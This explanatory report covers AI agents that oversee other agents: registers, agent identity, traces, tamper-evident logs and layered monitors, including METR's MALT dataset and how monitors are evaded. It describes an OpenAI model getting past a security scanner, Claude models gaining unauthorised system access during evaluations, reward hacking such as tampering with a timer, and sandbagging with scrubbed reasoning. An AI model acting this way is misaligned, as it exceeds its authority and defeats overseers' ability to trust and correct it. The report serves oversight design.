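# AI agents in governance work: monitoring other agents, collecting compliance evidence and overseeing multi-agent workflows

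## What governance work is being given to AI agents, and why

Organisations that run many AI agents have begun to assign other AI agents to oversee them. The overseeing agents read records of what the working agents did, hold back actions that break a rule, or collect evidence for auditors. The practice is new. Gartner, a research firm whose reports companies consult before buying technology, issued its first guide to this market on 25 February 2026. Gartner described deployments as "mainly prototypes or pilots", according to an article in The Hacker News (2026) contributed by the security vendor Orchid Security.

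Organisations give governance work to AI agents mostly because agents produce more activity than staff can read, and because more of that activity now changes things such as files, orders and bank balances. It is harder to say whether an organisation can rely on one AI system to check another, and the answer depends a good deal on which part of the checking the system does.

### Agents, workflows and a purchasing department

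An AI agent is a system that runs on a large language model, plans a series of steps and acts through tools, which are functions the model can call to reach something outside itself. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's body for testing advanced AI), sorts tools into three kinds. Perception tools fetch data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change the world outside, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. The distinction matters for oversight because an agent with only perception and reasoning tools can give bad advice, but somebody else has to act on it.

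A multi-agent workflow divides one task among several agents that pass work and instructions to one another. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a simple case in Magentic-One, a system of cooperating agents, where the web-browsing agent can give the files it downloads to the coding agent. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes a task, data or authority to another.

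Imagine, for a fuller case, a purchasing department that has split its work among four agents.

| Agent | What it does | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Turns a staff member's request into a specification with a quantity and a budget | The specification |
| Supplier research | Compares suppliers and picks one | The supplier's name and the quoted price |
| Ordering | Places the order | The order and, later, the invoice |
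| Payment | Matches the invoice to the order and releases the money | A payment record |

The department has two rules. Spending above €10,000 with one supplier in a week needs a person's approval, and whoever picks the supplier may not release the payment. Auditors call the second rule separation of duties. It is meant to stop anyone from sending money to a supplier they chose without a second party checking.

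Both rules apply across several steps. Three orders of €4,000 to the same supplier in one week total €12,000 and break the spending rule, though none would break it alone. To check the separation of duties, someone has to compare who acted near the start of the chain with who acted at the end. Agents make that comparison a little harder because two of them may run under the same login, and it is then unclear whether they count as two parties.

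### Watching, stopping and documenting

Governance here means keeping activity within the rules an organisation has set or must obey, and being able to show afterwards that the rules were followed. A governance function is one part of that work. Organisations have begun to give AI agents three such functions.

A monitor watches agents by reading the records of what they did and raising an alert when something looks wrong. In a purchasing department, for example, it would review the week's orders and report that one supplier had received €12,000 of business without a signature. By then the orders have gone out, and a person has to decide whether to cancel them.

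A gate between the ordering agent and the supplier's system acts earlier, by stopping or approving orders. It lets each order through, rejects it or holds it for a person to decide. It would hold the third order of €4,000.

Documenting serves outsiders, such as an auditor who visits in October and may want to know whether the approval rule existed and worked from July to September. Someone then has to collect every case in which weekly spending crossed the limit, the approval for each, and an explanation of any gaps. Most of this material covers weeks in which nothing went wrong, which a monitor does not need to report.

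Errors have different consequences in each job. If a monitor misses the €12,000, a breach goes unnoticed. A gate that blocks too much leaves a factory without parts, and a carelessly compiled evidence file misleads the auditor about a whole quarter. A good test result for one of these jobs is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do the other two.

### What makes the overseer an agent

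Before AI agents, companies did all three jobs with simpler tools, and many still do. The simplest is a fixed rule, such as a few lines of code that add up the week's orders for each supplier number and reject any order that takes the total past €10,000. A rule like this costs little to run, gives the same answer every time, and can be read by anyone, but it fails when a supplier has two entries in the database. A dashboard displays the totals, but a person has to look at it and spot the problem. In a single model call, a program sends a language model one piece of text, such as the research agent's reasons for choosing a supplier, and gets back a score. This handles free text better than a fixed rule does, but the model works only from what the programmer included in the call.

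An overseeing agent has tools and takes several steps. Suppose the department sends a €6,000 order to one supplier and a €5,000 order to another in the same week, and both invoices name the same bank account. The agent could fetch the two invoices, look up both firms in the company register, find that they have the same owner, and send a person a short case file, arguing that the true total is €11,000.

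The boundary is less firm than this suggests, because a fixed rule about shared bank accounts would catch the same trick once somebody thought to write it. The case for an overseeing agent therefore rests on the failures that nobody wrote a rule for. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue along these lines against the objection that companies should simply confine their agents and limit what they can do. They agree that confinement matters, but argue that it depends on being able to predict the failures.

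Simon Willison, a software writer whose views appear in Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*, leans toward the opposite view. He prefers detailed logs of what an agent does, which ordinary software can process, and he attributes much of what recently went wrong at the AI laboratories to poor basic security. For the purchasing department, he is mostly right. A sum in a database enforces the €10,000 limit better than any language model would, and the overseeing agent should handle only the remaining problems, such as disguised suppliers, odd justifications and invoices that do not quite match.

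### Volume, speed and the move from reading to acting

How much governance work is left for AI agents depends on how much freedom the working agents have. ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* describes a scheme, recommended by Gartner's analysts, that sorts agents into four levels. "Observe" agents only read. "Advise" agents draft and recommend, and a person carries out anything that follows. "Act with approval" agents can write data or send messages, but only after a person has agreed to each action. At the fourth level, agents act on their own within set limits, and people review exceptions, logs and overall results instead of individual decisions. At the first three levels, an agent's work has no outside effect unless a person acts on it or approves it, though that person may be tired. An organisation has most reason to want another system monitoring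 its agents at the fourth level, where no person checks each action first.

There can also be too many records for people to review unaided after an incident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said the volume of data made it impossible to follow events without AI, Cadena 3 reported.

The most widely repeated figure for the shift towards action is that the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Srikumar and Nguyen give it as one reason why time is short. The figure comes from Stein and measures downloads of tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents connect to outside software. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for MCP. A language model sorted them into perception, reasoning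 and action tools, and 14 human checkers agreed with its sorting 81% of the time. Stein then calculated the download shares from monthly counts, which were available for about a fifth of the servers that offer these tools. Action tools make up only 36% of the published tools.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. The count goes up when a developer sets up a new machine, and it leaves out tools that run on someone else's server. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. A rough check comes from Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, which reports that nearly a third of the MCP calls agents make in its products write something. The figure comes from a marketing page about one product, but it counts actual calls, and it suggests that people install tools that can act more often than agents use them to act. Software development also accounts for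 90% of the downloads, so the trend mostly reflects what programmers do and is weak evidence about purchasing departments.

The upward trend is still hard to dispute. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that in about a year published tools grew from around 5,000 to 177,000 and downloads from 80,000 to 14 million. The number of servers that let an agent make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later. Many of these are for cryptocurrency, where a transfer may be impossible to reverse. The payment agent in the example belongs to this small and fast-growing group.

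Many companies have so far managed by limiting how much their agents do without human involvement. Stein cites a survey of agent developers and users in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to ten steps at most before a person stepped in. A firm that works this way may not need an overseeing agent until it lets its agents run for longer.

### Gartner's "guardian agents"

The market term for overseeing agents is "guardian agents", which Gartner (2025) defines as AI-based technologies that support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI. Gartner divides them into three types. Reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use. Monitors track what AI systems do, so that a person or another AI can follow up. Protectors automatically adjust or block actions and permissions during the work. In *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, an explainer for managers, Gartner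 promises that guardian agents will leave people with fewer things to review.

The three types of agent, monitors, protectors and reviewers, only partly match the three governance jobs. Monitors watch other agents, protectors stop them, and reviewers could do either, depending on whether they read a document before or after it goes out. None of the three is meant to document compliance, although the 2026 guide requires products to make each agent's actions visible and traceable, which would supply information for that documentation.

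Products tend to combine these functions and use fixed rules alongside AI. On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced its own Guardian Agents, an extension of a security system named Project Perception. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*, sensors collect signals about areas such as identity, data and networks. The system computes a risk from these signals, and a team of AI agents supervises the working agents and responds as the risk rises. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) adds that fixed controls constrain the AI's judgement and that people still make the consequential decisions.

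*Microsoft announces Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives the example of an agent that approves expenses. If it starts doing something outside that task, Guardian Agents may restrict it to read-only access, require a person's approval, or shut it down. This is Microsoft's description of the design of a product that was still in limited preview, and it cannot show how often the system would catch a misbehaving agent or stop one that was working properly.

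### How large the market is

In June 2025 the analyst firm Gartner predicted that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. The press release gave no method. Gartner published the forecast with a webinar poll of 147 chief information officers and other IT leaders, in which 24% had deployed a few AI agents (fewer than a dozen) and another 4% (about six people) had deployed more than a dozen. People who attend a webinar on agents are unlikely to be typical. The poll also does not support the forecast, because its published results concerned agents in general, not guardian agents.

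Nearly 70% of enterprises already ran agents in production in 2025, according to The Hacker News's account of a survey by Team8, an investment firm with a network of corporate security chiefs. That is more than double the combined 28% in Gartner's poll of the same year. The Team8 figure is also hard to interpret, because the article defines an agent broadly, as any system that can answer and act, and gives no sample size. Gartner estimates that businesses spend less than 1% of their agentic AI budgets on agents that oversee other agents, and expects that share to reach 5 to 7% by 2028, according to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (March 2026).

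*Market Guide for Guardian Agents* (Litan and Plummer, 2026) forecasts that the market will grow 46% a year to more than $3 billion by 2030, according to a promotional page from the software vendor AgilePoint. That growth rate implies a market of roughly $660 million in 2026. According to the same page, the average Fortune 500 company will go from fewer than 15 agents today to more than 150,000 by 2028. A ten-thousandfold rise in two years is hard to take literally, and a buyer would be unwise to plan staffing around it.

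Investments and acquisitions are better evidence that companies expect demand. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, has funded 106 companies in AI observability (recording and inspecting what AI systems do), according to Cadena 3. In November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced that it would buy Fiddler, which traces agents' decisions and keeps audit records. The Wall Street Journal reported a price of roughly $400 million, according to AI Founders' *Your Agent-Ops Vendor Is Now Someone Else's Feature* (2026). CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, argued for the deal on the grounds that a company has to be able to tell a regulator or its own board what an agent did.

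Such takeovers are hard to reconcile with Gartner's advice that companies should have a neutral layer of guardian agents, independent of any one platform. Fiddler will become a module of CrowdStrike's platform, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, a tool for testing the security of AI systems. AI Founders point out that many independent vendors remain and can now market their neutrality. IT Brew reported that Gartner's analysts also want controls on the guardian agents themselves, including real-time monitoring and timestamped logs that nobody can alter.

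## The records an overseeing agent works from

An overseeing agent can only check activity that somebody has recorded. To apply the purchasing department's two rules, it needs a register of which agents exist and what they may do, an identity system that shows which of them took a given action and for whom, and a trace of what happened during the work. Most companies already keep similar records for their staff and servers, but these fit agents poorly.

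### A register of agents

A register lists the agents an organisation runs, with each agent's owner and the systems and data it may access. The entry for the payment agent might name the head of accounts as its owner and allow it to read orders and invoices and release payments. If the payment agent changed a supplier's bank details, the trace would show an ordinary edit. The overseeing agent would need the register to see that the payment agent had no permission to make it.

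In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum argues that existing inventories miss agents because they list servers, applications and users, and an agent is none of these. An agent has no network address of its own, so it does not appear in the infrastructure database. A subscribed application may contain five or ten AI features that each read different data, but the software list shows only the application. Agents also use people's logins or service accounts, so the access system shows a normal user and nobody notices that software is using that user's permissions 200 times an hour.

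Baum describes three common ways that agents end up missing from a company's inventory. Developers build one as a side project and forget to turn it off when they change jobs. Departments connect agents to outside tools without telling anyone. Vendors add agents, often switched on by default, to software the company already subscribes to, and some charge extra to show what those agents do. He thinks most chief information officers could not tell their board how many agents the company runs. He cites no survey, and he heads Roval, which sells software for this problem. But his explanation of why inventories fail does not depend on how many officers lack a count.

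Large providers have begun to sell the missing tools. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher, lists Google's Agent Registry, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and IBM's Governance Graph among them. The proposal describes these products as fragmented and specific to each vendor, so a company that uses several platforms may end up with several partial registers.

A register also goes out of date. Baum wants each entry to include the agent's "blast radius", meaning the damage it could do with everything it can reach. The blast radius changes whenever someone grants the agent a new permission, even if its task stays the same.

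### An identity for each agent

Nobody can check the separation of duties from a log if the agents share a login. Shared credentials create gaps in accountability, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US government's standards agency. NIST observes that people commonly give their own passwords to agents. It recommends giving every agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding these to the person or system that operates it. The log can then record that the ordering agent placed an order on behalf of Jana Novak in maintenance, instead of recording only that Novak placed it.

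Many developers give an agent an API key, a fixed string that opens a service to anyone who holds it, so a log of the key's use does not prove who used it. NIST prefers short-lived tokens restricted to a narrow purpose. For example, Novak might authorise the ordering agent to place orders of up to €5,000 for the next hour. An authorisation server would issue a token with those limits, and the ordering system would check it and record both the agent and Novak. Much of this is possible with existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give software limited access without handing over a password. It is harder with agents on employees' own computers, because those agents often run under the employee's account and can do whatever the employee can.

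An identity ties an action to a credential but does not show that the agent behaved properly. A security report covered by Enterprise Security Tech describes compromised agents with excessive permissions approving payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs.

NIST has not yet produced a standard for any of this. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. The project would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, which could include a supplier's sales agent. The paper asked the public, among other things, how to bind an agent's action to a person's authorisation. NIST received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and drew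 on them for ten design tenets published on 27 October. Under the tenets, agents should have identities distinct from those of the people they work for, their actions should be traceable to whoever launched them, and their access should be minimal, temporary and revocable.

NIST concedes that current technology does not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide, and in November it was still inviting comments on its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (A September executive order requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or "SI".) Companies that buy agent identity products today can therefore expect the guidance to change.

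### One entry in a trace

A trace is the ordered record of one agent run. It contains messages, tool calls, results and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The entry for the third €4,000 order might look like this.

| Field | Value | What an overseeing agent can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Friday, 14:02:11 | Which week's spending the order belongs to |
| Run | Purchase 3071 | Which other entries concern this purchase |
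| Agent | Ordering agent, version 2.3 | Whether the register lets it place orders |
| Acting for | Jana Novak, maintenance | Whether she may request this purchase |
| Model | The model requested and the model that answered | Whether a change of model preceded a change in behaviour |
| Tool | Place order | Whether the step changed anything outside |
| Arguments | Supplier 118, 40 pump seals, €4,000 | The week's total for this supplier |
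| Data read | Quote 552, second version | Whether the agent used the current price |
| Received from | Supplier research agent | Who chose the supplier |
| Approval | None | Whether a person signed, if the rules required it |
| Result | Accepted as order 8813 | Whether the later invoice matches |

Nothing in this entry looks wrong on its own. To find the breach, a monitor has to add the two earlier orders, which are in two other traces. This is easy only if all three traces identify the supplier in the same way.

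A shared trace format would make such comparisons possible across products. Srikumar and Nguyen would include at least the model called, the tools used and the data accessed, with rules on who may read the record and for how long. For every document an agent looks up, Sure would also record the query, who made it, whether access was allowed or refused and why, and the version of each source. Versions matter because an agent can follow its instructions and still apply a policy that the company replaced last month.

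Human decisions belong in the trace as well. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives a sample log from an agent that writes emails. The log includes a language model's reason for judging that the condition for human approval has been met. It then shows the system waiting for a person, who asks to change the date of an event. If the log recorded only a final "approved", a reader could not tell what triggered the review or what the person changed. The log is an illustration, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether such records help anyone find errors.

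### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

The nearest thing to a shared format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation. It calls the record of one timed operation a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to fields such as the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model and the amount of text processed. A monitor can then look for the same field in records from different products.

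When a program invokes an agent, OpenTelemetry's conventions always require only the type of operation and the model's provider. They require the agent's identifier "if applicable" and its version when available. Messages, including the arguments of tool calls, are optional, and OpenTelemetry warns that they probably contain personal data. A company that turns on tracing with the default settings may therefore learn that an agent called a tool, but not that it spent €4,000 with supplier 118. The fields OpenTelemetry listed for invoking an agent in spring 2026 also don't include the person the agent acts for or an approval, so companies must add these themselves.

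The field names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, traces the changes across versions, including one that replaced the field name for the model's provider. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing tools to keep writing the older format unless the user opts into the new one. This avoids sudden breakage, but a monitor may need to understand both formats. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions into their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. Wang, writing for the vendor TrueFoundry, advises companies to adopt the conventions but keep track of the version. He also notes that spans appear only if the agent's software produces them, and that they do not expose a model's private reasoning.

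### What recording everything costs

Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities and pulling credit histories. They argue, without giving figures, that logging every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents would make the records too expensive to keep and process. The bank may also be unable to collect everything, because different companies hold parts of the record and do not share them. Complete logs are also a security risk, and NIST reports that they often contain unprotected credentials.

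Sampling is one remedy. Network engineers, for instance, may log one in every 1,000 packets of data. Suppose the purchasing department places 50,000 orders a year and keeps the record of one in 100, chosen at random. If 2% of all orders lack a required approval, the 500 or so records kept will include about ten of them, enough to show that the problem is common. But sampling would probably miss the three €4,000 orders. There is a 97% chance that none of their records is kept, and only a one-in-a-million chance that all three are. This is less of a problem in networks because a single connection usually sends many packets, whereas a large payment may produce one entry.

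Keeping the suspicious records and sampling the rest would help, but the software often has to choose before there is enough information to identify the suspicious ones. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available to a sampling program when a span starts. They include the type of operation, the provider, the model and the server, but not an order's amount or outcome. A company can instead decide after the run, but then it has to collect and hold every record until the run ends.

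The other remedy is to record more where the risk is higher. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend this, arguing that an agent summarising meeting notes needs less attention than one running compliance checks on loan applications. The purchasing department could keep full records for ordering and payment, and only times and tool names for intake. This would preserve the records of all three €4,000 orders. The approach fails when a mistake starts in a part of the workflow that looked safe. If the intake agent misreads a request for 40 pump seals as 400, the detailed records show the ordering agent correctly buying 400, and the message that would explain the error was not kept. Keeping everything for a month before thinning it would reduce this problem, but would not help with errors found later. A legal duty to keep certain logs can also rule out both remedies for those records.

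For most companies, it seems better to start by choosing what to record according to risk, and to sample routine work when the aim is to estimate how often something goes wrong.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

Someone who can edit the log can hide a breach. For example, changing Monday's order from €4,000 to €400 brings the week's total down to €8,400, which is within the limit. A hash chain makes such an edit visible. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing even one character produces a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice create another text with the same fingerprint.

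Each entry in the chain stores the previous entry's fingerprint. The new entry's own fingerprint is computed from its whole content, including that stored fingerprint. The fingerprints in this example are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Stored fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, supplier 118, €4,000 | None | 7c1e |
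| 2 | Wednesday, supplier 118, €4,000 | 7c1e | a90b |
| 3 | Friday, supplier 118, €4,000 | a90b | 35d2 |

After the edit, Monday's entry has a new fingerprint, say e4f6, while Wednesday's entry still stores 7c1e. Anyone who repeats the calculation sees the mismatch. The editor can write e4f6 into Wednesday's entry, but that changes Wednesday's fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one stored in Friday's entry. If the editor corrects Friday's entry too, all three entries match again, and the only remaining sign of the edit is that the last fingerprint is no longer 35d2. Somebody therefore has to keep a copy of 35d2 where the editor cannot reach it. The department could send the latest fingerprint to its auditor every evening, so that only the current day's entries could be changed unnoticed.

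In February, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof" manner. According to Biometric Update's summary, the October tenets call for a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter. "Tamper-evident" is the more accurate term for a hash chain, which exposes edits but doesn't prevent them.

A hash chain can show that nobody changed an entry after it was written, but not that the entry was true. If the ordering agent sends an order for €40,000 and logs €4,000, the chain preserves the false figure. It is safer for the software that carries out the order to write the entry, so that the agent does not report on itself. That does not work for intent, because an agent's stated reason is also text generated by the same model.

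The chain also does not prove that the log is complete. An order sent through an unlogged connection never enters the log, and the remaining entries still fit together. To find the missing order, someone has to compare the log with records that the agents do not control, such as supplier invoices and bank statements. If the bank shows four payments to supplier 118 and the log shows three, the chain does not show which record is wrong, and a person has to find out.

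## How monitors read agent activity, and how much they catch

Once the purchasing department has reliable traces, a monitor can pass them to a language model along with written criteria for what should raise an alert. In tests, the best monitors catch most of the misbehaviour that researchers have labelled. But nearly all runs in an ordinary company are harmless, so most of the alerts these monitors raised there would be false.

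### From a trace to an alert

Suppose the payment agent changes the bank details of supplier 118 and then pays a €6,000 invoice into the new account. A monitor has to work out from the records whether the supplier or a fraudster asked for the change.

The builder of a monitor must first decide what the model sees. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, which describes a commercial monitor for coding agents, reports that more context almost always helps. But full transcripts are slow and expensive to process, and most of their text is tool output. Apollo Research therefore leaves out the tool output and keeps everything else, which makes the monitor slightly less accurate. This works better for coding agents than for AI agents that handle purchasing. When a purchasing agent reads an invoice, the invoice is tool output, and without it the monitor could not compare a new account number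 with the one the supplier printed.

Very long runs need a further compromise, which is to split the transcript into chunks. When METR (2025), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, did this in its experiments, it repeated the first five messages in each chunk so that every chunk showed what the task was. A breach that spans two chunks may still look harmless in both.

Watcher's written instructions require the model to give a severity score, with severity defined as the loss of control that an action causes or reveals. The model has to consider whether the user authorised the action, who is affected, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it makes later actions harder to observe. Apollo Research prefers this kind of judgement to fixed rules because the same action can be good or bad. For example, installing a software package may be what the task needs, or it may bring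 in malicious code. Apollo also found that every attempt to shorten the instructions made the monitor worse.

Watcher scores severity from 1 to 10. The right-hand column below applies its scale to the purchasing department.

| Severity | When Watcher blocks the action | A possible case |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Never | The payment agent opens an invoice it did not need |
| 4–6 | Only under strict settings | It reads a file of passwords that has nothing to do with its task |
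| 7–8 | Under permissive settings too | It gives itself lasting permission to edit supplier records |
| 9–10 | Always | It sends money that nobody clearly authorised |

The €6,000 payment would score 1 if the supplier had asked for the change and the department had approved it, and 9 otherwise. The monitor can score it correctly only if the request and the approval are in what it reads.

The alert threshold is the score at which the monitor reports a case. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but raises more false alarms. Watcher's default is 6, and a bank might choose a lower number than somebody building a personal website. METR used a scale from 0 to 10 and found that most models rarely gave a score between the two ends, so moving the threshold from 4 to 7 changes very little with such a model.

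In the last step, escalation, a person receives the alert and decides what to do. A model that also gives a reason for its score, as METR's monitors did, helps the reviewer know where to start in a long transcript. Watcher Live can also block the action by itself, which strictly makes it a gate. A companion product, Watcher Analyze, reads past sessions. Apollo Research introduced Watcher in February in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) and promised that it would detect more than twenty kinds of failure. The live version concentrates on harm that is immediate and hard to reverse, such as leaked data. A slower and more capable model can check a few minutes later for less urgent problems, such as an agent exaggerating its research results.

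### A cheap check on everything, an expensive one on a little

Few organisations would pay for a strong model to read every step that every agent takes, so most monitoring systems at scale work in layers. Watcher has three layers. Fixed rules first approve or reject the easy cases, such as actions that only read data. A small, fast language model then scores the rest and passes any doubtful cases to a larger model, which makes the final decision on them.

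Out of 10,000 actions in Apollo Research's own traffic, the rules decide about 5,500 and the small model reviews the other 4,500. The large model reviews about 600, and Watcher blocks fewer than ten. The whole system adds 3 to 5% to the cost of running the agents, and a cheaper configuration adds 1 to 3%.

On the company's test set, the standard configuration caught 92.9% of high-severity actions (8 or above) and blocked no benign ones. The set contains 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions, and Apollo Research made the bad ones by inserting failures into real coding sessions. A researcher labelled just over 100 attack steps by hand, and the company used language models, checked against those labels, to label cases at scale. The company also adjusted the monitor's context, models and thresholds to do well on its evaluations, so the results probably overstate the product's performance somewhat.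 Neither figure covers severities 4 to 7, where judgement is hardest. Even if all 1,965 calls had been benign, blocking none of them would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%, or 150 in 100,000 harmless actions.

The best-known cost reduction comes from a different sort of monitor. The AI company Anthropic uses classifiers to scan conversations with its Claude models and block help with dangerous tasks such as making chemical weapons. The first version added 23.7% to computing costs, and the second adds about 1%. Srikumar and Nguyen present this reduction as a model for companies that deploy agents.

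Anthropic achieved the saving in two steps. It first put a classifier that needs little computation in front of one that needs much more. It then replaced the first classifier with a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally while it writes. Because the model produces these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. It flags about 5.5% of exchanges for closer checking, according to a summary by United Nations University. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper, reports that the final system needs over 40 times less extra computation than running a single strong classifier on every exchange, and 8 times less than two layers without the probe. Layering alone therefore reduced the extra computation roughly fivefold, and the probe reduced it a further eightfold.

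Layering also makes false alarms less disruptive. Anthropic explains that the first check can flag exchanges more readily because the system sends a flagged exchange to a better classifier instead of refusing it. Wrongly refused requests fell from 0.38% to 0.05% of harmless traffic.

A company that uses agents should not expect to match the 1% figure. A probe needs access to the inside of the model, which customers who rent a model over the internet do not normally have. They need a small language model as the first layer instead, as in Watcher. Also, Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous knowledge in a conversation, and recognising that an agent's actions over forty steps have exceeded its authority may well be harder.

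Layering can also cause missed cases, because the strong model never reviews anything the first check clears. If the first layer catches 95% of bad cases and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches about 90%. Apollo Research chose its small model partly because it tends to send too many cases to the next layer.

### How AI laboratories monitor their own agents

The laboratories run some of the most capable agents, and several incidents in the summer of 2026 forced them to describe how they monitor those agents. Many of their changes concerned which activity the monitors covered and how much of a run the monitors checked at once.

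OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. When it reached a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped. In one case it got past a security scanner through a sequence of steps that, like the three €4,000 orders, could each look acceptable on their own.

OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run in real time. If the model appears to be on course to bypass a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It published no detection rate, and the model did not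 always repeat its original misbehaviour in the replays. Replaying known failures is also a fairly easy test, because the next failure may look different. The first version of the safeguards interrupted people too often, and OpenAI has been adjusting it since.

By August OpenAI wanted to go further with monitoring. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited this and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen monitoring through all stages of training. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the released model, that readers should weigh the absence of observed failures against the limitations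 of the monitoring.

Anthropic's largest gap was in coverage. The company had monitored its internal coding agents for some time, but it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts from evaluations. During some of those evaluations, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic began a full transcript review on 23 July and found incidents dating back to April. It wrote in September that its pre-release audits had given no sign of misalignment this severe.

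Sampling lowers the detection rate. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad runs it reads, but reads only one run in ten, will catch 8% of all bad runs. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. For evaluations, it added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

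Coverage can also fail by accident. The classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's disclosure, adds that Anthropic did not notice at the time. A monitor that is switched off raises no alerts, so its dashboard looks much as it would if there were nothing to flag. An organisation can guard against this by comparing the number of runs the monitor read with the number that took place.

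Human reviewers can also dismiss correct alerts. Anthropic, which uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so the faulty environments stayed in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### METR's dataset of misbehaving agents

None of these accounts gives a detection rate, and measuring one requires runs for which the right answer is already known. In October 2025 METR released a collection of such runs, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which covers two kinds of misbehaviour.

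An agent is reward hacking when it earns a good score by exploiting or ignoring the rules of a task. In one MALT run, the agent had to speed up a program that trains a model. It handed in the existing reference model as if it had trained it. An agent is sandbagging when it deliberately performs worse than it can, for example by inserting errors to look like a weaker model or by giving up on a problem it could have solved.

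MALT contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 runs and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with some behaviour worth labelling. METR labelled the other 8,229 as presumed harmless, but it expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong and left these runs out when it tested monitors.

For the dataset, METR found 103 runs of unprompted reward hacking by looking for suspicious scores and keywords. It found no severe unprompted sandbagging, so it created examples by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform or sabotage its work without getting caught. A second model then removed any mention of these instructions from the written reasoning, so the monitor could not simply read that the agent was following them.

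METR's monitors were ordinary language models with a short prompt. Given a random bad run and a random harmless one, the best monitor scored the bad run higher about 96% of the time for reward hacking and 91% for sandbagging. METR set the alert threshold to allow a 5% false-alarm rate, roughly what its staff could check during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

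The monitors missed some surprisingly obvious cases. In one run, the agent tampered with the clock that timed its program and left a code comment describing the trick. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave the run a score of 0, with the incorrect explanation that nobody had manipulated any timers. METR thinks that better prompts and more capable models would fix many of these errors.

### What a monitor loses without the written reasoning

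Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but the companies that use them cannot always see it. METR tested how much this matters by hiding the reasoning from its monitors. The monitors became noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging. Their detection of reward hacking hardly changed, although few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide.

The likely explanation is that reward hacking leaves evidence in the work itself. If an agent rigs a test, the rigged code is in the trace, but a deliberate mistake in a calculation looks the same as an accidental one unless the monitor can read the agent's reasoning. In the purchasing department, a monitor could find a duplicate payment without seeing that reasoning. It would have much more trouble telling whether a research agent chose a poor supplier on purpose, because the trace would show only a poor choice.

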